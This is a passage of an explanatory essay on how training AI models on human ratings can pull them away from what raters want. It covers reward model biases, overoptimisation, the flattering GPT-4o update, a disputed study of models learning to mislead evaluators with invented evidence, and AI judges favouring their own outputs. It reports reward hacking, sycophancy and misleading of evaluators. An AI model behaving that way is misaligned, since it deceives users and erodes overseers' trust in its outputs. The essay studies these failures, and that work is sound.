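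The researchers conclude that attractiveness can override fidelity, but participants may not have noticed much difference in fidelity. A straight line through the two results would put the AI faces about 19 points ahead when both sides were equally attractive. That is a crude estimate from two contests, but it gives no sign that realism won the photographs any votes. Mannering's participants had no reason to look for a difference in realism, though people can sometimes see one when they do. In Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants who knew that some faces were synthetic identified them more often than chance.

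The researchers acknowledge that the 124 points don't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard. They chose the two sides to differ greatly in attractiveness, and a model that makes prettier faces has no advantage when a user asks for a picture of a map or a bowl of fruit.

### From raters to reward models

Developers train image reward models on comparisons much like these. At least ten of the 18 image generators on LMArena's open-weight leaderboard in August 2026 had received some training on human preferences.

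Mannering and colleagues tested which facial features raise a reward model's score by using an editing model to alter 100 celebrity portraits, one attribute at a time. They applied each of 40 attributes, such as "blond hair", "chubby", "young" and "attractive", at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 images. They then scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the strength of the edit. They list only the five strongest correlations for each model, so some entries below are upper limits on the size of the correlation.

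| Scoring model | Correlation with "attractive" | Correlation with "young" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | At most 0.41 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| MPS | 0.49 | At most 0.32 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | At most 0.27 |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | At most 0.31 | At most 0.31 |
| CLIP | At most 0.27 | At most 0.27 |

The first five are reward models trained on human preferences. "Attractive" was the strongest correlate for all of them except ImageReward, for which it was "narrow eyes" (−0.39). With captions that described each picture, the correlation with "attractive" disappeared for ImageReward and usually shrank for the others.

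Several of these reward models start from CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP's own scores didn't follow attractiveness in the same way, which suggests that the bias came from the preference training. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a less convincing control because, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, it learned from people's aesthetic scores, mostly those of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Mannering and colleagues nevertheless class it as a model without human preference data. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues also found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to pass its usual threshold for high quality, and those mentioning men were less likely.

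When the editing model makes a face more attractive, it may also change other attributes, such as how young or sharp the face looks. The researchers therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models that they say was trained partly on real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both collections. Attractiveness should not affect the scores, but it accounts for about 12% of their variation, which is a substantial share.

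### Younger faces, and sometimes more feminine ones

Mannering and colleagues then used reward models to guide image generation. An image generator starts from random noise, and a method called ReNO repeatedly adjusts that noise to raise the reward model's score without changing the generator. The researchers gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 as the reward model.

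Before the adjustment, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well, and its faces averaged 0.15 on a scale of predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, they averaged 0.87. The average for SDXL-Turbo's faces rose from 0.49 to 0.69. Scores from HPSv2.1 rose for both generators, even though it takes the prompt into account and the new faces fitted the prompt less well. Some of the apparent gain in attractiveness may come from removing visual faults, and the attractiveness predictor matches human labels on only 81% of celebrity photographs. Neither problem seems large enough to explain PixArt-α's rise from 0.15 to 0.87.

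In a smaller test of 300 PixArt-α images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed the other way. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all the others looked younger. Fine-tuning a generator with PickScore as the reward also made faces younger and more often female.

The shift towards women depends on the reward model. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found that HPSv2.0 favoured pictures of men, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore, the two that Mannering and colleagues used, slightly favoured women. They trained a video generator with each reward model and gave it prompts that specified a person's ethnicity but not their sex. By their measure, men made up about 90% of the people shown before this training. That share rose to 96% with HPSv2.0, but fell to 61% with HPSv2.1 and 69% with PickScore.

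The human choices used to train these models differ in the same direction as the models do. In HPSv2.0's training data, people chose the picture of a man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's training data, they chose the picture of a woman more often for 11 of 18. So people's choices don't consistently favour women's faces.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used ReNO. ImageReward may be the partial exception on attractiveness, but in this study it turned more than 39% of female faces male and 76% of non-White faces White. A model in the HPS series turned 89% of non-White faces White, and CLIP turned 36%. CLIP had no preference training, so raters can't be responsible for all of this.

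Sexual content increased most with PickScore. The prompts described people doing ordinary things, such as holding a phone, yet the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore's training data came from an app that told users to click the image they preferred. Sexual interest is an obvious possible reason for those clicks, and would make the link with mate choice unusually direct, but the study didn't examine users' reasons.

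### Is the preference a mistake?

Whether a rater is wrong to favour the more attractive face depends on what they were asked to judge. If they were asked which picture they like, a sincere answer can hardly be wrong, and liking the face is as good a reason as liking the colours. If they were asked which image is better, the person's beauty shouldn't decide between two equally sharp photographs. But "quality" is a loose term, and a portrait photographer might reasonably think a flattering picture is better. If the prompt asks for an unattractive face and the rater has to judge how well the picture follows it, choosing the attractive face is an error.

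Raters can usually tell which image matches a prompt when asked directly. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired a correct but unusual image with a more typical one that broke the prompt. One prompt described an animal beside a pond with only one small branch behind it. The accurate picture showed a cockroach, and the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. Asked which image matched the prompt better, most annotators chose correctly for 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs showing people and 82% of the object pairs. PickScore was right in only 31% to 34% of cases, and ImageReward in 48% to 62%. The six annotators were researchers and graduates, so ordinary users might do worse. Still, much of the metrics' failure seems to come from using a model of general preference to judge accuracy.

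In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models gave the higher score to the image that fitted the prompt when the prompt asked for ugly features such as poor lighting. HPSv3 did so in 38% of cases, against 91% for CLIP. The researchers accept that most people may share the preference HPSv3 learned, but argue that it shouldn't overrule an explicit request. An attractive default is much easier to defend for users who don't specify anything than for an illustrator who needs a plain or frightened face.

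Attractive faces might also win under the fidelity instruction because they look more real. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) showed people 109 real faces and told them that about half were AI-generated. Participants were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, although PsyPost reports that very unattractive faces also seemed more real to women. But PsyPost (2023) describes an earlier study in which 610 people rated real and AI-generated faces on 14 attributes, without being told that any were artificial. Faces that seemed attractive, symmetrical and smooth-skinned were less likely to pass as human. Perhaps people have since learned different signs of fakery, or the results depended on which faces were used. Either way, we can't safely assume that raters treat beauty as evidence of realism.

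### Changing the question or correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the bias from reward models after training. Their correction is

adjusted score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ so that the adjusted scores would stay close to the originals but carry as little information as possible about attractiveness. They tested the correction on four reward models and five image generators, with prompts that described faces without mentioning attractiveness. Before the correction, the correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, generally lower than in the editing experiment. Afterward, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

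This shows that the correlation is easy to remove, but some of it may reflect real differences in image quality. A face with misshapen eyes is both less attractive and a worse image, so a correction that ignores the cause could penalise a well-made face for looking good. The correction also should not apply when a prompt asks for someone attractive. A better test would be whether the adjusted scores agree more closely with those of raters who have carefully checked the images for faults.

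Changing how people give ratings could keep the bias out of the data. In *ImageReward* (2023), annotators marked problems in each image and rated its fidelity and its match to the prompt before ranking the images. *HPSv3++* (2026) separates the questions further by having annotators choose the best and worst of six images once for following the prompt and once for aesthetic quality. Its guidelines define aesthetic quality largely as realism and list over-smoothed skin as a fault.

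ImageReward's weaker attractiveness bias fits the idea that such procedures help. Participants who spent longer on Mannering's survey also tended to show less bias, though that trend could be due to chance. But ImageReward's images and annotators also differed from those used for the other reward models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

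## Does training on ratings pull outputs away from what raters want?

Training on ratings can pull outputs away from what raters want, but it doesn't have to. Raters who overvalue polish will still push a model towards better outputs if polished outputs are usually the good ones, but they can make outputs worse if polish tends to come at the expense of substance. Training that helps at first can also go too far and leave outputs worse than they were at the start.

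### Substance and polish under one reward

Suppose a model's outputs vary in substance s and in polish p, which stands for all the surface features together. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The reward model has learned from raters that

reward = a × s + b × p

The best policy again multiplies each output's probability by e^(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With bell curves, this moves the averages and leaves the spread unchanged:

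change in average substance = (a + ρb) / τ

change in average polish = (b + ρa) / τ

Let a be 0.3 and b be 0.6, so that polish counts twice as much as substance, and let τ be 1. Average substance rises by 0.48 standard deviations if ρ is 0.3, but falls by 0.12 if ρ is −0.7. The average reward rises in both cases, by 0.56 in the first and 0.20 in the second, so a developer who watched only the reward would think both training runs had succeeded. Substance falls whenever ρ is below −a/b, which here is −0.5.

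The correlation probably differs from prompt to prompt. An answer can easily have both a clear layout and a correct leap-year rule. But in an answer limited to 50 words, a digression on Julius Caesar leaves no room for the exception about century years, which makes ρ negative. The prompt for an unattractive face is an extreme case, because the more attractive the face, the worse it fits the request. The French arena is weak evidence that ρ is not strongly negative in general, since correcting the votes for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less with capability benchmarks. But that result compares whole models, and the relevant correlation is among one model's outputs.

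### The same equation in breeding

Breeders have a formula for what happens to several traits at once when they select on some of them. The breeder's equation for correlated traits is

Δz̄ = Gβ

where Δz̄ lists the changes in the average traits, β lists the force of selection on each trait, and the matrix G contains the traits' genetic variances and covariances. In the model of substance and polish, G has ones on its diagonal and ρ elsewhere, and β is (a/τ, b/τ). Lande's equations for the tail and the preference have the same form, with selection acting only on the tail.

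The same algebra covers both cases, so in both a strong enough negative correlation can make a trait fall even though selection favours it directly. This doesn't mean that training resembles breeding in other ways. G includes only the variation that offspring inherit, whereas all the variation in a model's outputs counts in training. Breeders select again in every generation, and mutation and recombination supply new variants. The training formula reweights the outputs that the starting model could already produce, and does so only once. It also keeps a and b fixed, so it has no equivalent of Lande's B, the link that lets a preference change along with the trait.

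Real outputs don't follow neat bell curves, but the Price equation doesn't need them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove what amounts to a special case of it for training under a KL penalty. For any behaviour g that someone can score in an output, and for weak training pressure,

change in average g ≈ Cov(g, reward) / τ

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs. With substance as g, this gives (a + ρb)/τ again. Under strong pressure the relevant covariance is with e^(reward/τ), so a few rare outputs with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

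Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The researchers then drew several answers from a language model for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where the reward models had scored agreement higher, and less common on the others. The study judged answers by correctness, so the result concerns what raters would want after checking the facts.

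The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model makes the mistake. Suppose an agreeing response scores 0.5 points higher than a correction and τ is 1. A model that agreed half the time will agree 62% of the time after training, but one that agreed 2% of the time will reach only about 3%.

### How training overshoots

With a linear reward and bell curves, any change that helps at low pressure helps even more at high pressure. Real tastes are seldom like that. One heading may help a reader, but a heading above every sentence doesn't. Suppose, then, that substance and polish are uncorrelated and that an output's true value is s − 0.25p², so that too little or too much polish lowers it. The reward is still 0.3s + 0.6p. If k = 1/τ is the training pressure, average substance rises by 0.3k and average polish by 0.6k, which gives

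change in average true value = 0.3k − 0.25 × (0.6k)² = 0.3k − 0.09k²

| Pressure k | Change in average reward | Change in average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| 1 | +0.45 | +0.21 |
| 1.67 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2.5 | +1.13 | +0.19 |
| 3.33 | +1.50 | 0 |
| 5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

True value peaks when k is about 1.67, at which point the average output is one standard deviation more polished than at the start. Once k passes 3.33, the outputs are worse than before training, even though the reward is still rising. AI researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

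An imperfect reward doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and others in which quality may also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The linear reward produces steady improvement when ρ is 0.3 and immediate decline when ρ is −0.7.

Overshoot can also come from a single rare output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score. The worst output's spurious score is so high that its reward is 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the best output and 0.48 for the middling one. The starting model produces the best output 60% of the time, the middling one 39% and the worst 1%, for an average acceptability of 0.78. At τ =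 0.05 the average rises to 0.88, because training mostly replaces the middling output with the best one. At τ = 0.005 it falls to 0.66, and at τ = 0.002 to 0.40, where the model almost always produces the worst output. The reward correctly ranks the two outputs that the starting model usually produces, but it ranks the rare worst output above both, so training at low τ makes that output common.

### When maximising a proxy must do harm

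Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several good features, resources are limited, and the proxy measures only some of those features. In this model, fully maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on it could raise a measured feature instead.

Whether this does harm depends partly on the starting point. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

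Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition, compactness, that was supposed to guarantee harm. Neth objects that it does so only if the unmeasured features can fall far enough, and that it wrongly excludes cases in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacements:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state keeps some unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches a best state.
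- Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

A feature of an AI answer is unmeasured in this sense if raters can't perceive it at all. For example, raters with no time to look up a cited article can't tell whether it exists. Actual Balance seems plausible here, since an answer whose references are all invented is usually worse than an ordinary one, however well it reads. But the argument also requires the unmeasured feature to compete with the measured ones for resources, and inventing a reference doesn't always make an answer more pleasing. Neth stresses that these results are about the long run. A KL penalty stops training short of the maximum, and the theorems don't establish how soon the harm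 begins.

### Overshoot in experiments

Researchers found overshoot early in work on language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to write summaries under KL penalties of different strengths. Moderate optimization against the reward model produced summaries that people preferred, but further optimization made them worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Some of the worst summaries contained rows of question marks and the phrase "pls halp". The reward models were reasonably accurate on ordinary summaries. One scored the human-edited version of a summary higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of human evaluators preferred it.

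That experiment used the choices people make when they see the outputs as its standard. It shows a reward model diverging from raters, but it couldn't have revealed the raters' own mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, since asking people at every step would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled the comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and training used only the proxies. The proxy scores kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then fell. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, points out that with larger proxies the peak came later and the fall was gentler. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

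gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The example with true value s − 0.25p² gives a similar curve, d × (0.63 − 0.4d), which falls more steeply at large d. Adding a KL penalty during training did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so its benefit was much like that of stopping early.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgments as the standard of quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the overshoot and may have made it worse. Perhaps training optimised other features instead of length.

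*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overshoot as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overshoot, though each round helps less than the last.

How much more data helps is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

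√min(log M, KL)

where M is the number of comparisons and KL is how far the policy may move from the starting model. If the policy may move only a little, extra comparisons don't help. If it may move a long way, the comparisons become the limit, and moving further risks overshoot. They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and found the number that gave the highest gold score when the proxy picked the winner. The square root of log M fitted these peaks very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy) and M itself fitted badly (0.571). Plain log M did almost as well, at 0.990, so the square root is less certain than the general flattening.

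If the formula held with no offset, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory also assumes that the labels reflect what is truly good, with at most some random noise. In the model of substance and polish, unlimited comparisons would give a perfect estimate of b but leave its value at 0.6, so more data brings the policy closer to what raters choose on screen without correcting those choices.

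Some recent training runs have gone wrong almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 0.43 in accuracy on 320 test cases. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The study's full title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so the model may have lost many of those points by avoiding an answer. These figures concern a proxy reward for legal answers and don't by themselves show that human ratings cause the same problem.

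### Wrong answers that convince people

In the gold-model experiments, no person had to read the final outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also produces outputs that fool people. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answer, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a story answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare the evaluators' approval with correctness.

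| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators reported that the trained story model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. Because the evaluators were trying to be accurate, a preference for polish can't fully explain the result. After training, their quick judgments were further from the ones they would have made with time to check.

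Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup was faulty. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't receive the story at all. The story model could therefore learn only to sound right. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

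They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training on the reward from arena votes now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They reran only this one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming setup had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

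*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors, who say that many companies still train with truncated text and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit. For a rater who can't see substance, a is close to 0, so substance changes only through its correlation with what the rater can see. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing stories. The experiment is good evidence about what happens when nobody in the process can check the answer, but weak evidence about ordinary training.

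### Training on ratings that improved substance

In the corrected rerun, a reward learned from people's votes improved substance by a wide margin. The voters had never judged these stories and had only compared chatbot answers in an arena, but their general preferences still favoured correct answers once the reward model was given the source.

Lambert reports that in the recipe for the open model Tülu 3, training on preferences made the model chattier but also better at mathematics, coding and following instructions than it had been after fine-tuning on example answers. He also cites similar gains reported by the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. The tests of these skills have checkable answers, so the gains don't just reflect raters' immediate impressions. But an AI judge made most of Tülu 3's comparisons, so its results are better evidence for the training method than for human raters.

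*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had been trained on ratings to one with 175 billion that had not. Such a strong preference probably reflects real usefulness, since the larger model often failed to follow instructions at all. But raters' choices on screen can't by themselves separate usefulness from presentation, so the result is weaker evidence of the training's success than it is often taken to be.

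Training on ratings isn't guaranteed to improve a model. Lambert quotes a 2023 report on the Qwen models in which preference training raised human ratings and lowered benchmark scores. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Voters saw the kind of answers they preferred, but other users could learn little from the high rank about the model they could download.

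### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on ratings in a widely used product also happened in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

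OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In the simple model, the new mix of rewards gave agreement more weight relative to substance. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve, and agreeing with people is an easy one.

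Before release, automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The update therefore pleased users when they rated it but served them badly later.

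OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so its explanation is an informed guess. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because the mistaken belief in it is then their own. This might make clicks especially risky, since a paid annotator who reads a stranger's question has less reason to defend the stranger's error. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has led models to mislead people in practice, but they doubt the evidence about paid annotators.

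### Loss of variety

Training can also make outputs more alike. With bell curves and a linear reward, training shifts the outputs without reducing their spread, so the narrowing must come from rewards of another shape. Suppose raters have a favourite amount of polish, and the reward falls by 0.25p² for an output at distance p from it. At τ = 0.2, the variance of polish shrinks to 29% of its original value.

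A preference for typical text can have a stronger effect, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't prevent it. If the reward includes α times the log probability of the text, as Zhang and colleagues propose, training raises the probability of each equally useful output to the power 1 + α/τ and then rescales. With their lower estimate, α = 0.57, and τ = 0.2, three equally good story endings that the starting model produces 60%, 30% and 10% of the time would shift to about 93%, 6.5% and 0.1%.

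The experimental evidence is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which training on human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following. It also cites research in which some families of models lost most of their variety while learning from example answers, before any training on preferences.

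Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models to write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the locations, characters' names and other elements varied. Larger models told more varied stories if they had only learned to predict text, but less varied ones in the released versions that follow instructions. Developers often train such versions with both example answers and preference training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. In the researchers' own training runs, however, example answers alone reduced variety, and more examples reduced it further.

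Raters who compare two answers never see the whole range of what a model produces, so their choices can't reflect a loss of variety. That loss matters later, for instance to a novelist who asks for ten plots and gets the same one each time. It also matters to people with minority tastes, such as the raters who like shorter answers, because a model that always writes at the majority's favourite length never gives them the length they want.

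Loss of variety isn't inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two of a model's answers to the same survey question matched, and compared that with how often two people's answers did. At first, the answers of three of their four instruction-tuned models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four models came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved both kinds towards the human level.

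This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues, who found that more examples made stories more alike. The results probably differ because fine-tuning copies how varied its examples are, and survey answers from thousands of people vary more than a typical set of model answers for instruction training. Springer and colleagues also found a way to preserve variety. They labelled the documents in the first stage of training by topic and other features, and later taught the model how to respond without changing how it chose those features. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between their 2.5-billion-parameter model and its version before instruction training. Neither group trained on human ratings, so it is still unclear how much variety a model can keep while learning what raters like.

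## Can taste and output escalate together?

The calculations about AI training so far have kept the raters' taste fixed while the outputs moved towards it. A fixed taste can do a lot of harm, as the example of the 60 cm tail showed, but runaway selection needs a preference that grows along with the trait. AI training could link the two through AI judges related to the model they score, or through readers who get used to AI writing. Researchers who have looked for this link have mostly found it weak or missing, although outputs have sometimes escalated without it.

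### What would take the place of B

Let p be an output's polish, in standard deviations above the starting model's average, and let y be the raters' appetite for polish. Suppose they give the output a reward of yp − 0.25p². This reward is highest at p = y/0.5, and enough rounds of training will bring the model's average polish there if nothing else holds it back. If y is 0.6, the average stops at 1.2.

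Now suppose that y rises by m for every standard deviation that average polish rises. The average settles at

average polish = 0.6 / (0.5 − m)

With m at 0.25, the average goes twice as far, to 2.4, and with m at 0.5 or more it never settles. If people instead tire of polish as it becomes common, m is negative, and at −0.25 the average stops at 0.8.

This is Lande's model with different labels. Here m corresponds to B/G, how far the preference moves for each unit the trait moves, and 0.5 corresponds to α. In Lande's model, genes that birds inherit together link the preference to the trait, but the formula is the same if shared training or habit links them. So for AI, we need to know how much taste changes when outputs change.

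### A fixed reward model

When a developer trains a policy against a finished reward model, m is zero. The reward model doesn't change during training, so anything that goes wrong is overshoot towards a fixed target.

Even so, training in rounds can look much like a runaway. With the simpler reward 0.6p, which has no ideal amount of polish, and a KL penalty of strength τ = 1, one round of training adds 0.6 standard deviations of polish. If every round restarts from the original model, the average never exceeds 0.6. If each round starts from the last round's result and measures the KL penalty from there, ten rounds raise the average to 6 standard deviations above the original model's. Unlike in a runaway, polish grows by the same amount each round, and nobody's taste changes.

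Developers also periodically replace their reward models, using new comparisons. If the taste of the people or AI judges making them has changed in the meantime, m is no longer zero.

### Do a model's writing and judgement change together?

An AI judge is the most obvious candidate for a link between taste and output, because the judge and the policy may be versions of the same model. If training makes a model both write more predictably and favour predictable writing, trait and preference change together. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini tested this on two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training.

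Every copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's predictability by its average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the untrained model of the other family gave to each token. Every copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that the judge would pick each story as the better one, averaged over both orders of presentation. They then estimated how this probability changed with the difference in surprise, holding length constant. A negative slope means that the judge favours the more predictable story.

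| Stage of training | Surprise of OLMo-2's stories | OLMo-2 judge's slope | Surprise of Zephyr's stories | Zephyr judge's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 1.915 | −0.057 | 2.105 | +0.024 |
| Example answers | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 24.9% lower | +0.023 |
| Preference comparisons | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 24.0% lower | +0.076 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | No such stage | No such stage |

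The writing became clearly more predictable, but the judges' taste hardly changed. The table's largest shift towards preferring predictable stories was OLMo-2's, from −0.057 to −0.069. The stories in a typical pair differed by 0.40 units of surprise, so this shift would raise the chance of choosing the more predictable one by about half a percentage point. With every method the researchers used to score surprise, the estimated growth in each judge's preference was below one point. The upper bound on that growth was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

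OLMo-2's untrained judge leaned towards predictable stories by only about 2.5 points, so these bounds can't exclude a doubling of that lean. Each pair also combined stories from two different stages of training, which makes a taste for predictability hard to separate from a taste for the work of more or less trained models. A follow-up was meant to use pairs that differed only in predictability, but raising the randomness of the writing also produced stories that contradicted themselves.

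Nearly all of the change in the writing came from imitating example answers, before any preference training, so it is a poor example of selection by raters. The judges did change in other ways. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judge came to favour longer stories more strongly (the slope on length rose from 0.071 to 0.175), while OLMo-2's judge moved the other way. When asked for the more "creative" text, one of Zephyr's trained judges chose a version of a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. That judge is unreliable, but this failure isn't a growing preference for what the model already writes.

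### Judges that favour their relatives

No judge in that study read stories by its own model family, so the result doesn't show whether models favour their own kind of writing. Biologists measure B by comparing a male's sons with his daughters. The AI equivalent is to test whether a model family's judges favour that family's writers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did roughly this with four open model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges never scored their own answers, only those of a sibling model or another family. Qwen's answers were the strongest and deserved to win more often, so the researchers separated favoritism from quality by comparing how often each family's answers were supported by its own judge and by the other three. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

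Much of the family effect seems to come from familiarity. Judges gave each token of a relative's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Their result fits the story experiment, in which the writing of the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families also became increasingly familiar to their own trained models. A model could favour text that it predicts well without favouring generally predictable text.

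More recent models show the same favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. All eight judges placed their own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Some of this may have nothing to do with style, because a model that rates a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it and also mark down answers that recommend something else.

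Not every study finds that judges favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant favouritism in any of three families after controlling for the answers' quality and difficulty. Favouritism is also small compared with other faults. In Awuni's experiment, reversing the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs.

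AI judges probably show something like a positive B, since models that write in a certain way tend to favour that way of writing. But this can drive a runaway only if the next judge is derived from the favoured model. A developer would meet that condition by using each model to judge the training of its successor, but not by keeping the same judge or borrowing one from another model family.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

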